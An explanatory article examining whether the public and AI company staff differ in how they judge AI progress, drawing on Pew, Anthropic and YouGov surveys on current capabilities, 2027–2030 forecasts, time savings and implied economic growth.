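# How the Public and AI Insiders Judge AI Progress: Comparison with People and Extrapolation from Trends

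## What are the two ways of judging AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and people disagree widely about where it is heading. One common explanation is that they judge progress in different ways. On this account, the public compares what a system can do today with what a person can do, while the people who build AI look at how much the systems have improved and expect the improvement to continue. If so, the two groups could agree on every fact about current systems and still expect very different futures.

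Human comparison means judging an AI system by how well it does a task compared with a person today. A translator who finds a machine's version clumsier than their own is making a human comparison, and so is a newspaper that reports a chatbot passing the bar exam. Trend extrapolation means predicting what AI will do by continuing a measured rate of past improvement. Second Thoughts' essay *AI is Racing Forward* quotes a late 2024 example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that "if you just eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", AI that can do anything people can do seems due by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay.

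Amodei's forecast mixes the two habits, since he gets the date from the trend but defines the endpoint by comparison with people. Company leaders also compare AI with people without using a trend. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, judged the field to be 70 to 80% of the way to AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. So the claim can at most be about which habit each group relies on more.

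### Level, rate and a worked example

People can judge AI progress by its level, which is how capable systems are now, or by its rate, which is how fast that capability is changing. Measuring the rate requires giving the same test at two dates. In AI, the test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which systems are scored.

Suppose an AI system does 2% of the tasks in some job, and a year ago it did 1%. Someone who looks only at the current level says that the system is far from matching a human worker. That is true today, but it is a forecast only if we also assume that the next few years will look much like this one. Someone who extrapolates from the trend might add one percentage point a year, which gives 2 + *t* per cent after *t* years, or double the share each year, which gives 2 × 2^*t* per cent.

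| Years from now | Adding one point a year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% |
| 5 | 7% | 64% |

All three people accept the same facts. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which forecast is better, because a straight line and a doubling curve both fit 1% and 2%. Next year's measurement won't help much either, because a slightly different list of tasks could easily produce the gap between 3% and 4%. By the third year the forecasts are 5% and 16%, which is far enough apart to show that at least one is wrong.

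The doubling forecast also has to fail eventually, because a sixth doubling would have the system doing 128% of the job. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the mistake of extending a doubling without limit the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it until it leaves for college. His objection is a good one, but it is weaker against the 64% forecast because it gives no date for the slowdown. Growth could flatten when the system does 5% of the job or 90%, which would affect the worker very differently.

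The doubling time in the example, meaning the time a quantity takes to double, is one year. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski explains a shortcut for slower growth in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period gives the approximate doubling time, so something that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity roughly a thousandfold, which few people guess correctly (psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias). Forecasters therefore like to draw such growth on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the axis represent equal multiplications. A straight line on such a chart indicates exponential progress, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, and readers who take it for ordinary steady growth will badly misread it.

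Somebody had to write the list of tasks in the example, and their choices can skew the result. Second Thoughts imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. Its medals suggest that it will soon win every event, but it has never entered one with an opponent or a teammate. The essay argues that AI tests may mislead in the same way, because testers prefer tasks that have clear right answers and need little outside context, which are also the easiest tasks to train an AI on. Passing the bar exam is such a task, unlike practising law. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar complaint about tests that a machine can mark. A rate measured accurately on well-defined tasks may still overstate the rate on messier ones.

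This allows for a position that the three forecasters leave out, which is that AI is moving very fast but still has very far to go. Second Thoughts compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, whereas most people picture either a speedboat on a lake or a tired rower. In 2024, it concluded that AI able to do everything people do was not near. It based this on how far AI still had to go, and did not dispute that progress was fast.

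### The public, AI experts and insiders

"The public" means adults sampled to represent a country's population. In most of the relevant studies, that country is the United States. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024. They belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other traits.

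There is no list of AI experts from which to draw a sample like that, so Pew Research Center made its own from everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. Researchers found email addresses for 7,933 people, and 1,013 completed the survey. Pew says the results represent only the people who responded. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large technical research meeting, to a summit on AI in finance and a conference on algorithms in government, so an "AI expert" in this survey may be an engineer, an ethicist or someone who sells software to banks.

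Insiders are a narrower group, made up of staff and leaders at the companies that build leading AI models. The largest direct comparison of insiders with the public comes from Anthropic. It polled 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The insiders polled all worked for one company and were answering their employer's questions. Some may not be researchers, since Anthropic also employs lawyers, recruiters and sales staff.

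Treating experts and insiders as one group would hide real differences, since a professor and a company engineer can both be AI experts and see the industry quite differently. In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the experts at private companies. That question was about trust and doesn't directly measure forecasts.

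### One chart, two readings

A chart in Anthropic's March 2026 report on AI and the labour market can be read in two very different ways. For each broad group of occupations, a blue area shows how much of the work AI could in theory speed up, and a red area shows how much of it people actually bring to Claude. The blue area uses 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who gave a task 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could by itself make the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The red area counts a feasible task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use, with full weight when Claude does it automatically and half weight when Claude only assists. In computer and mathematical jobs, the blue area reaches 94% and the red area 33%.

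Anthropic attributed the gap partly to the limits of current models and partly to the slow diffusion of the technology, meaning its spread into everyday work after it becomes technically possible. Laws, software requirements and the need for human checks delay this spread. For instance, authorising drug refills is rated as fully feasible, but the researchers had not seen Claude do it. They expected the gap to close as capabilities advanced and adoption spread.

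A day later, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero (2026) discussed the same chart in *Anthropic’s New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*. Romero noted that in legal jobs the blue area comes close to 90% and the red area barely passes 20%. Romero granted that Anthropic's expectation was reasonable but thought the gap could equally be a "diagnosis of AI's bounds", a sign that systems which do well in tests do much less well in real workplaces. Romero also thought Anthropic had asserted that the red area would grow without saying enough about how.

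The chart doesn't show which way of judging progress is right, because it shows levels at a single point in time and not how fast they are changing. Anthropic reported that 97% of the tasks it observed people doing with Claude were among those rated feasible. This supports treating the ratings as an outer limit on use, but leaves open whether use will ever reach that limit. The blue area is probably too small by now, since it reflects what models could do in early 2023. It also counts tasks that AI makes twice as fast, which is a much lower bar than AI being able to take them over.

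The red area could stay small even if AI is capable of more. It leaves out other companies' products, and it gives assistance only half weight. If programmers used Claude for every feasible task, but only as an assistant, the red area would reach about 50%, far short of the blue. Supporting Romero's reading would require evidence that people tried AI on the uncovered tasks and found it inadequate, while supporting Anthropic's would require a second chart from a later date. Even fast growth in the red area wouldn't show that AI will transform the world. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania separates that prediction from the prediction that AI will get much better very fast. Hanania thinks the prediction of fast improvement has come true but is still waiting for the transformation.

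### Where the two habits come from

Comparing machines with people is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) avoided arguing over the meaning of "think" by proposing the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Later comparisons used board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Anyone can understand the result of such a match, but it reveals little about how fast machines are improving. Chess programs' ratings had been rising for decades before 1997, and the match marked the year in which one of them passed the best human.

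Trend extrapolation came into computing through the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and chip makers planned around "Moore's law" for decades afterwards. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) extended the idea to technology in general and complained that earlier generations had expected the future to be much like their present. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he contrasted an "intuitive linear view" with a "historical exponential view". He said that when people call an invention a hundred years off, they mean a hundred years at today's rate of progress, and he thought that much progress would take 25 years.

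Kurzweil's opponent, then, is the person in the example who adds one point a year. That person also extrapolates, but draws a different line. The common claim about the public tends to treat this person and the one who looks only at the level as the same, although they make different mistakes (if they are mistakes) and different evidence would correct them. Marcus's objection is more basic, because he questions the trend lines themselves. Scaling laws describe how AI models improve as developers add data and computing power. Marcus says in R&D World that these laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, not properties of the universe.

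### The claim in three parts

The common claim bundles together three statements, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. The public and insiders differ about the present, that is, about what AI can do now.
2. They differ about the rate of change.
3. The cause of the difference is their way of judging, rather than their information, their experience or their interests.

A survey can separate views of AI's current ability from views of its rate of progress by asking about both. In 2026, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do on its own today and what share it would do in 12 months. Workers with at least 15 years' experience put today's share about 10 percentage points lower than beginners did, according to *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, in The New Indian Express. Yet people in occupations with high and low exposure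 to AI expected a similar increase over the coming year. The respondents were all Claude users, so they don't represent the public, but their answers show that views of AI's current ability can vary separately from views of how fast it is improving.

The statement about causes is much harder to test. Someone who has heard only the 2% figure cannot extrapolate from it, even if they want to, so an apparent habit of mind may reflect missing data. Experience with AI products may matter even more. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in April 2026 that one group of people had formed its opinion from the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, and another from using the newest paid models for professional programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy said in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that the two groups were talking past each other.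 If so, both groups may be comparing AI with people, but using different products to do it.

IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic's staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and can often try unreleased models, while more of the public do manual or service work. A plumber and a programmer who each predict how much of their own job AI will do can give very different numbers and both be right. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* also points to Anthropic's conflict of interest, since the company sells Claude in a market where valuations depend heavily on what people expect AI to do next.

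TecnoAndroid also suggests a way to narrow down these causes. If privileged access explained the disagreement, the two groups should disagree about today's AI as well as about its future. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because staff who have watched successive models from the inside have also had a closer view of how fast AI improves. A cleaner test would be to give people from both groups the same product and the same past figures, such as the 1% and the 2%, and pay them for accurately predicting the next figure.

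## Do the public and AI company staff disagree about today's systems or about the future?

Anthropic's survey of its own staff and the US public comes close to that test. It is an opinion poll, not an experiment, but the researchers asked both groups mostly the same questions and asked about current and future AI separately.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and AI company staff rate current systems much alike but disagree about the next few years. The popular form of the claim predicts disagreement about both. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described most people as finding AI only modestly useful, and many of its builders as worried that it could destroy humanity. It concluded that for many people AI is "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If the public is that unimpressed, it should rate current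 systems much lower than staff do.

### The people and the questions

The five researchers include Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who advises Anthropic on economics. They wanted to know why forecasts of AI's economic effect range from almost nothing to explosive growth. People might disagree about how fast AI will improve or how fast businesses will adopt it, so the questionnaire had separate questions on capability, adoption, autonomy (how much AI does without a person), time savings, and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs.

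Park Junghwan's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report and its appendix, describes how the researchers collected the answers. Anthropic polled staff from every department between 9 and 12 August 2026, and Morning Consult questioned the public online between 11 and 23 August. Morning Consult drew a separate sample on each of eight days, and some people answered more than once. Removing the repeat respondents reduced 16,395 completed questionnaires to 10,980. The researchers recalculated the weights so the sample matched US adults on age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. They left the 1,334 staff replies unweighted, so those figures describe the staff who chose to respond.

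People sign themselves up for Morning Consult's opt-in panel. It excludes adults who don't use the internet, and the researchers accept that weighting may not correct every other difference. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a more expensive alternative, a randomly recruited panel. Pew telephoned 286 of the 9,750 members who took part in a spring 2026 survey. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* notes that random recruitment reduces self-selection in its own survey. But random recruitment doesn't eliminate self-selection, since Pew's response rate is 3% after counting everyone who ignored an invitation or later dropped out.

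People who join online panels probably spend more time on computers than average and may have encountered more AI. If so, Morning Consult's sample probably overstates what the whole public expects and understates the gap between the public and AI company staff.

The researchers' main question was when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Each answer shows whether a person thinks AI can do the task today, and whether they think it will be able to by 2027 or 2030. For questions that needed a target year, the researchers asked half of the adults about 2027 and half about 2030, but asked all the staff about 2030.

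NDTV reported that staff expect AI "to make" a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which is a stronger prediction than that AI will be "able" to make one. For the stronger prediction to come true, someone would also have to set the system to work on a suitable problem, and other scientists would have to recognise the result as important. A person could therefore think AI will have the ability by 2030 and still doubt that it will have made such a discovery by then.

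### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2027

The contrast is clearest for one of the harder tasks, designing, carrying out and publishing a scientific study. TecnoAndroid gives the answers for today and 2027, and the range in the share of people who think AI will never manage a given task. The Nobel figures are from Sacher and colleagues.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
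| AI can do a scientific study today | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do one by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never be able to do the task | 19–40%, depending on the task | 2% at most |

On the scientific study, the gap between the groups grows from roughly zero to about 52 percentage points between two dates less than a year and a half apart. About two thirds of the staff evidently believe that AI lacked this ability in August 2026 and will have it by 2027, compared with about one in eight members of the public.

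These percentages leave out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Including the undecided adults would lower the public's Nobel figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%, slightly widening the gap with staff. More importantly, a good part of the public has no forecast for 2030, so these people are neither comparing AI with humans nor extrapolating from a trend.

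The agreement about today is harder to interpret than the disagreement about 2027, because two groups can both answer 25% for unrelated reasons. An Anthropic engineer may have watched a model run an experiment and get the analysis wrong, while a member of the public may be guessing from a news story. According to TecnoAndroid, the groups were also closest on the complex tasks, so their match on scientific studies doesn't show that they agree on all eight tasks.

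The public's rating of current AI also depends heavily on how researchers describe the task. Anthropic (2026) published an earlier survey, the Anthropic Public Record, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. It covered 14 workplace tasks, and 75% of respondents said that AI was as good as people or better at "research", compared with 44% for service and support. In 2026, only a quarter of Americans said the same about designing and publishing a study. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen that far between the two surveys. Many people in the earlier one probably took "research", on a list of office tasks, to mean looking things up, which is much easier than designing and publishing a study.

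So the public doesn't seem to have the generally low opinion of current AI that the popular version of the claim assumes. People think it is good at some things and poor at others, and on at least one difficult task, the share who rate it highly is about the same among the public as among the people who build it.

### A public that also expects change

The survey gives less support to the idea that the public ignores the rate of progress. Someone who judged AI purely by its present level would give the same answer for 2027 as for today. Yet the share of adults who think AI can do a scientific study rises from about 25% for today to 38% for 2027, and Sacher and colleagues list US adults' expectation of rapid advances as a key finding. Nearly two in five expect AI to be capable of Nobel-level science within about four years, a view that looks cautious only in comparison with 91%.

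The public is divided. Some adults expect the same progress as the staff, others expect it later, and between 19% and 40% think that AI will never do a given task as well as a professional. The common claim that the public judges AI's future by what it can do today best fits the people who answer "never", but even they may not be doing that. A person can know how fast AI has improved and still believe that machines have firm limits, for instance because they think original science takes something no computer could have.

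The researchers asked both groups to compare AI with a skilled professional. The public's lower numbers for 2027 are therefore unlikely to come from holding AI to a different kind of standard, although people may have pictured different professionals. But the answers don't show how people judge AI when nobody prompts them. A member of the public who normally thinks about how fast AI is changing and an engineer who normally compares it with a colleague would both have had to answer in the same terms.

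The date alone also doesn't show how staff who chose 2027 arrived at it. They may have extended a trend line, repeated what their colleagues say, or drawn on what they had seen of unreleased models. If they took "today" to mean the models on sale, that knowledge would affect their answers about 2027 but not those about today. So the match on today's AI doesn't rule out privileged access as an explanation.

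Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The Nobel figure rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any item. Random variation between samples of this size would rarely produce a five-point change, although opt-in panels can shift in other ways. The public may also have been reacting to the news. A week before the second survey, Axios reported that Anthropic insiders had publicly warned that AI could end humanity this decade, and a reader could reasonably infer that AI was becoming very capable. Whatever the cause, the public can't have a firm view of how fast AI improves if its expectation about 2030 moves this far in a month.

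### Work, time savings and economic growth

The gap is just as wide in people's predictions about their own jobs. On average, US workers expect AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic staff expect 75%. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers.

Occupation explains only a small part of the difference. IT之家 reports that workers in skilled trades, production and transport gave the lowest figures. But even those in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do only 33% of their work, five points above the average for all US workers and 42 points below Anthropic's staff. Narrower occupational categories might explain more, because this one groups civil engineers who inspect bridges with programmers.

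Staff don't seem to think that giving work to AI means less work for people. In the same poll, 95% of them expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year. They also estimated how much of the work of building a leading AI model is done by AI. The median estimates were 51% today, 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% by 2030. These are personal estimates, not company forecasts, but they may help explain the staff's other answers. People who think AI already does half the work of improving AI have a reason to expect fast improvement that most of the public has never had to consider.

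The two groups also report very different experiences of using AI now. For tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document or drafting an email, 26% of US adults who use AI at work said they need a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Among the staff, 85% said they need half the usual time or less.

This is a disagreement about the present, and it complicates the finding that the groups agree about current AI. They give similar answers when they compare AI's abilities with a professional's, but different answers when they report how much it helps them. Axios's remark about AI being underwhelming in daily use therefore has some merit if it refers to usefulness. A person can believe that AI writes as well as a professional and still save little time with it, because they have to check the result, paste it into another program or explain the background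 first.

The researchers calculated economic growth by feeding five of each person's survey answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September, so respondents didn't have to forecast it themselves. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that the model treats every job as a collection of tasks. AI speeds up some tasks, takes over others and leaves the rest unchanged, while new tasks may appear for people to do. The outcome depends on what AI can do, how much of the work it does without a person, how much time it saves and how quickly businesses adopt it.

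The median US adult's answers imply that the economy will grow by 5.4% in 2030, while those of the median member of AI company staff imply 17.1%. The US economy grew by 2.2% last year. It would take about 32 years to double at that rate, 13 years at 5.4%, and less than four and a half years at 17.1%.

Both results imply surprisingly fast growth. Anthropic built the model around three scenarios, and in the one it labels "extreme", AI outperforms people at most knowledge work, does nearly all of it autonomously and drives growth to 15% a year. The median employee's answers go beyond that scenario. The median adult's answers give growth of 5.4%, about two and a half times last year's figure. By comparison, growth in the middle scenario roughly doubles to rates last seen in the boom after the Second World War, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. The September repeat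 gave 5.6%, so the public's result wasn't a fluke of one sample.

Few of the adults would recognise 5.4% as their own forecast. Combining several moderate-sounding answers in a model can produce a growth rate that nobody had in mind, and people have no reason to check whether their views on email and job losses imply a plausible one. The calculation for the public also rests on only 3,259 people, who were in the half of the sample asked about 2030 and answered every question the model needed. They make up about six in ten of that half, and because they had an opinion on every question, they probably follow AI more closely than the rest.

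In the researchers' breakdown, beliefs about how much time AI saves on a task contribute more than any other answer to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. The two groups' different expectations for the economy in 2030 therefore depend heavily on something people can judge from their own work today. A large part of the disagreement may be about how useful AI is now, whereas the common claim is that it is entirely about the future and comes from trend lines and habits of mind.

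### How much could experience explain?

Americans who use AI a lot answer more like Anthropic's staff than those who have never tried it, which is consistent with the idea that experience with AI raises expectations. Among adults who have never tried AI tools, 28% expect AI to be capable of at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who use it regularly at work and 96% of staff. Regular use at work is therefore associated with 28 points of the 68-point gap between adults who have never tried AI and staff.

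The gap is harder to explain when people are asked about their own work. Regular AI users in computing, engineering and science resemble Anthropic's staff in occupation and habits more than any other group in the survey does. They expect AI to be able to do 40% of their work, which is only about a quarter of the way from the average US worker's 28% to the staff's 75%.

Even these shares may overstate the effect of experience, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to start using it. According to the Anthropic Public Record, about 6% of Americans were using AI every day both at work and at home in late 2025. Nearly two thirds of these heavy users said they try new technology early, compared with 30% of the general public, so some of their optimism surely came before they used AI.

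On the other hand, "regular use" may mean something different inside Anthropic. By August 2026, the AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) that individual employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Those hours include time spent waiting for a person to respond, which takes up about 80% of a session. An American who asks a chatbot to tidy up a few emails each morning also counts as a regular user, but has seen very little of what agents do. The survey can't show how such a person would answer after six months with a team of agents.

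Anthropic's survey of Claude users gives a reason to doubt that experience changes beliefs about the rate of progress. Expectations about the pace were similar across experience levels and occupations, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Users who delegated more work to Claude expected it to take on a larger share in the coming year, The New Indian Express reports, but they may have started from a higher share rather than expected a larger increase. The survey also included nobody at the inexperienced end of the scale.

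Sacher and colleagues favour experience as the explanation, partly because of people's unemployment forecasts. Most staff expect the US unemployment rate to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expect it to be around 8% or lower (it is 4.2% now). Within both groups, though, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship has nearly the same slope. The researchers infer that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of what AI can do. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) likewise attributes the disagreement to what the groups see rather than how they think.

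The finding counts against one version of the claim, in which the public and insiders think about AI in altogether different ways. People in both groups who hold the same belief about their own jobs draw much the same conclusion about everyone else's. But the finding concerns only the last step of the reasoning, from what AI can do to what happens to jobs. The common claim is about an earlier step, where people form a view of what AI will be able to do. Two people could form that view very differently and still agree on everything that follows from it. The slopes could also match because people who find AI alarming may give high numbers to every question about it, whether or not they work at Anthropic.

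### A company polling its own staff

Anthropic has a commercial interest in high expectations, as Truthdig also stresses. Its staff may still have told the pollsters what they sincerely believe, but they may have absorbed those beliefs from their workplace.

A third set of answers suggests that people outside Anthropic can also expect enormous change. In the 48 hours after Anthropic put its economic model online in September, 23,075 people in 146 countries took a shortened version of the questionnaire on its website. Their answers imply growth of 12.5% in 2030, which is much closer to the staff's figure than to the US public's. The respondents were heavily self-selected, since most people wouldn't seek out an AI company's economic scenarios. Still, few of them can have had access to unreleased models, so a strong interest in AI seems to go with high expectations even without inside knowledge.

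Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the report's authors, argues that the staff's answers are useful because he estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may foreshadow what happens elsewhere. TecnoAndroid doubts that this experience will transfer so easily, because Anthropic has built its work around Claude, while most firms must fit AI into far less flexible structures.

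Reported time savings can be used to check who is right before 2030. If McCrory's estimate holds, by early 2028 about 59% of Americans who use AI at work should say that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less, the same share as among Anthropic's staff in August 2026. If the share is still near 26%, then the staff were describing an unusual workplace, and their forecasts for everyone else deserve less weight.

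## What do opinion polls show about how the public sees AI?

Pollsters usually ask about AI in one of three ways: whether it does a task better or worse than a person, whether it will do more good than harm, and whether it is developing too fast. The wording matters a great deal for finding out how people judge AI. Asking whether AI drives better than a person makes people compare the two, even if they would never have thought to do so. A large number of such polls may therefore reflect only pollsters' preference for comparing AI with people.

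### Polls that ask for a comparison

In a 2024 survey, Pew Research Center asked US adults and AI experts to think about AI "today" and say whether it would do each of eight tasks better than, worse than or about the same as people whose job it is. The table shows five of the tasks, with the public's answer first in each cell and the experts' second.

| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Not sure |
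|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% / 41% | 15% / 18% | 33% / 31% | 26% / 9% |
| Drive someone somewhere | 19% / 51% | 20% / 17% | 37% / 26% | 23% / 5% |
| Write a news story | 19% / 33% | 20% / 15% | 41% / 47% | 20% / 4% |
| Provide customer service | 19% / 42% | 19% / 16% | 47% / 38% | 16% / 4% |
| Write a song | 14% / 16% | 19% / 16% | 43% / 62% | 23% / 6% |

Pew Research Center stressed that few Americans think AI would do better than people at any of the eight tasks it asked about. The shares range from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnoses. Including people who think AI would be as good as a doctor raises the 26% to 41%, which is more than the 33% who think AI would be worse. Depending on the task, 16% to 29% of Americans were not sure, compared with 4% to 16% of experts. Experts judged AI's songs more harshly than the public did.

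Anthropic's Public Record survey gives a much more favourable impression, partly because Anthropic counted the answers differently. Anthropic asked how well an AI tool could do each of the 14 workplace tasks today, without mentioning people in the question. The comparison with people must have been in the five possible answers, since Anthropic counted the top three as rating AI "as good or better" than people. It therefore counted the middle answer in AI's favour, including in the 75% for research.

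Customer service is the closest match between the two surveys. In Pew Research Center's survey, 19% said AI would do better, and the figure rises to 38% with those who said it would do about the same. Anthropic's figure for service and support is 44%. The six-point gap between 38% and 44% could easily be due to the different samples and scales, or to a year of improvement in chatbots. The two surveys thus got similar results but were summarized in opposite ways, one as showing that few people think AI would do better and the other as showing that the public's assessment was "fairly high".

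YouGov (2026) asked a broader question about thinking and reasoning. Between 29 May and 1 June, 43% of Americans rated AI worse than humans, 21% about the same and 17% better. Adults under 45 were more likely to rate AI at least as good as humans (48%) than worse (38%).

Pollsters sometimes build a comparison with people into questions about the future too. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI will solve problems that the best mathematicians can't. The question calls for a forecast but uses human ability as the benchmark, much as Amodei did when he predicted AI that can do anything people can do. Someone could answer by thinking about a trend and still appear to have compared AI with people. In Britain, YouGov's *Which do you think is more likely to be better* (2026) asked people to choose between cancer specialists and a specialist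 AI program for spotting early breast cancer on a scan, which leaves even less room for any other way of judging.

An open question would be a better guide to people's own habits. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The question was about a technology, so the answers can't show whether people judge chatbots by comparing them with a person. They do suggest that many people who rate AI "today" are rating a chatbot, though about half of adults don't use one.

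Journalists' interviews come a little closer to unprompted opinion. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quoted Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He was picturing where the technology might go, not rating how well it drives now. His answer doesn't fit the common claim, though one driver can't show what the public thinks.

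### Do people forecast from what AI can do today?

If people judged AI's future by its present abilities, they should expect it to replace workers mainly in jobs that they think it already does well. Pew Research Center's 2024 survey allows a rough check, because respondents also said which occupations they thought would have fewer jobs in 20 years as a result of AI.

People were not consistently more likely to expect job losses in fields where they rated AI higher. Of the eight tasks, they rated AI highest at medical diagnosis, but only 28% expected fewer doctors, while 45% expected fewer musicians even though people rated AI lower at writing songs. For both driving and writing news stories, 19% thought AI would do better than people, but 33% expected fewer truck drivers and 59% expected fewer journalists.

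The check is rough because employment depends on more than ability. People may think patients will always want a human doctor, or that the law will require one. Among the experts, 41% thought AI would diagnose better than a doctor, but only 18% expected fewer doctors.

Truck driving best fits the common claim. Experts were much more likely than the public to think that AI already drives better than people, and 62% of them expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Many Americans may have doubted that self-driving trucks would spread because self-driving cars hadn't impressed them, or because they had never seen one. The claim doesn't hold for musicians. The two groups were about equally likely to think that AI writes better songs than people, and 45% of the public expected job losses, compared with 35% of experts.

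Across the whole economy, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs within 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Yet no more than 26% of the public thought AI was already better than a professional at any of the eight tasks. Many of those who expected fewer jobs must therefore expect AI to improve, or think employers will accept work that is worse but cheaper.

### Expected benefit and expected ability

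Pew Research Center's survey found that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% expected a negative effect, 33% expected an equal mix, and 16% weren't sure. Stanford University's annual AI Index reuses Pew's data in the public opinion chapter of its 2026 edition, so the gap reported there isn't a separate finding.

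The 39-point gap is in answers to a question about AI's benefits, so it doesn't necessarily show a disagreement about how capable AI will become. Someone who thinks AI will soon do every job may expect a disaster, while someone who thinks it will never be more than a handy assistant may expect a modest improvement. An expert who extrapolates from trends could expect either benefit or harm.

Other answers in the same survey show that people can expect AI to become very capable without expecting much benefit from it. About 40% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "think on its own" within 20 years, compared with 25% of experts. The public was also more likely to expect AI to cause major harm to humans, by 35% to 20%. But only 17% of the public thought AI would probably make people more productive, compared with 73% of experts. Some experts may have rejected "think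 on its own" because they found the phrase meaningless, not because they thought it unlikely. Even so, these answers suggest that the public does not expect AI to stay weak.

Experts also disagree widely about AI's benefits. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. Both groups had published or spoken at the same set of conferences, so it is unlikely that only one had seen the trend lines. Views differed less by employer, with 63% of experts at private companies and 55% of those at universities expecting a positive effect. The public's figure was 17%, so a commercial interest in AI can't explain most of the gap between experts and the public.

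Income may explain some of the gap between AI experts and the public. The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026) cites a 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 60% of people in US households earning over $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in people's daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning under $50,000. AI experts tend to be well paid, so the gap may partly reflect who expects to gain from AI and who expects to lose.

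People can also think AI is good at a task and not want its help. Even for research and data analysis, where Americans rated AI's ability highest in the Public Record survey, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own job, according to Anthropic. Across the survey's 14 tasks, people were more accepting of AI where they thought it was more capable. But a poll that asked only whether people wanted AI at work would greatly understate how capable they think it is.

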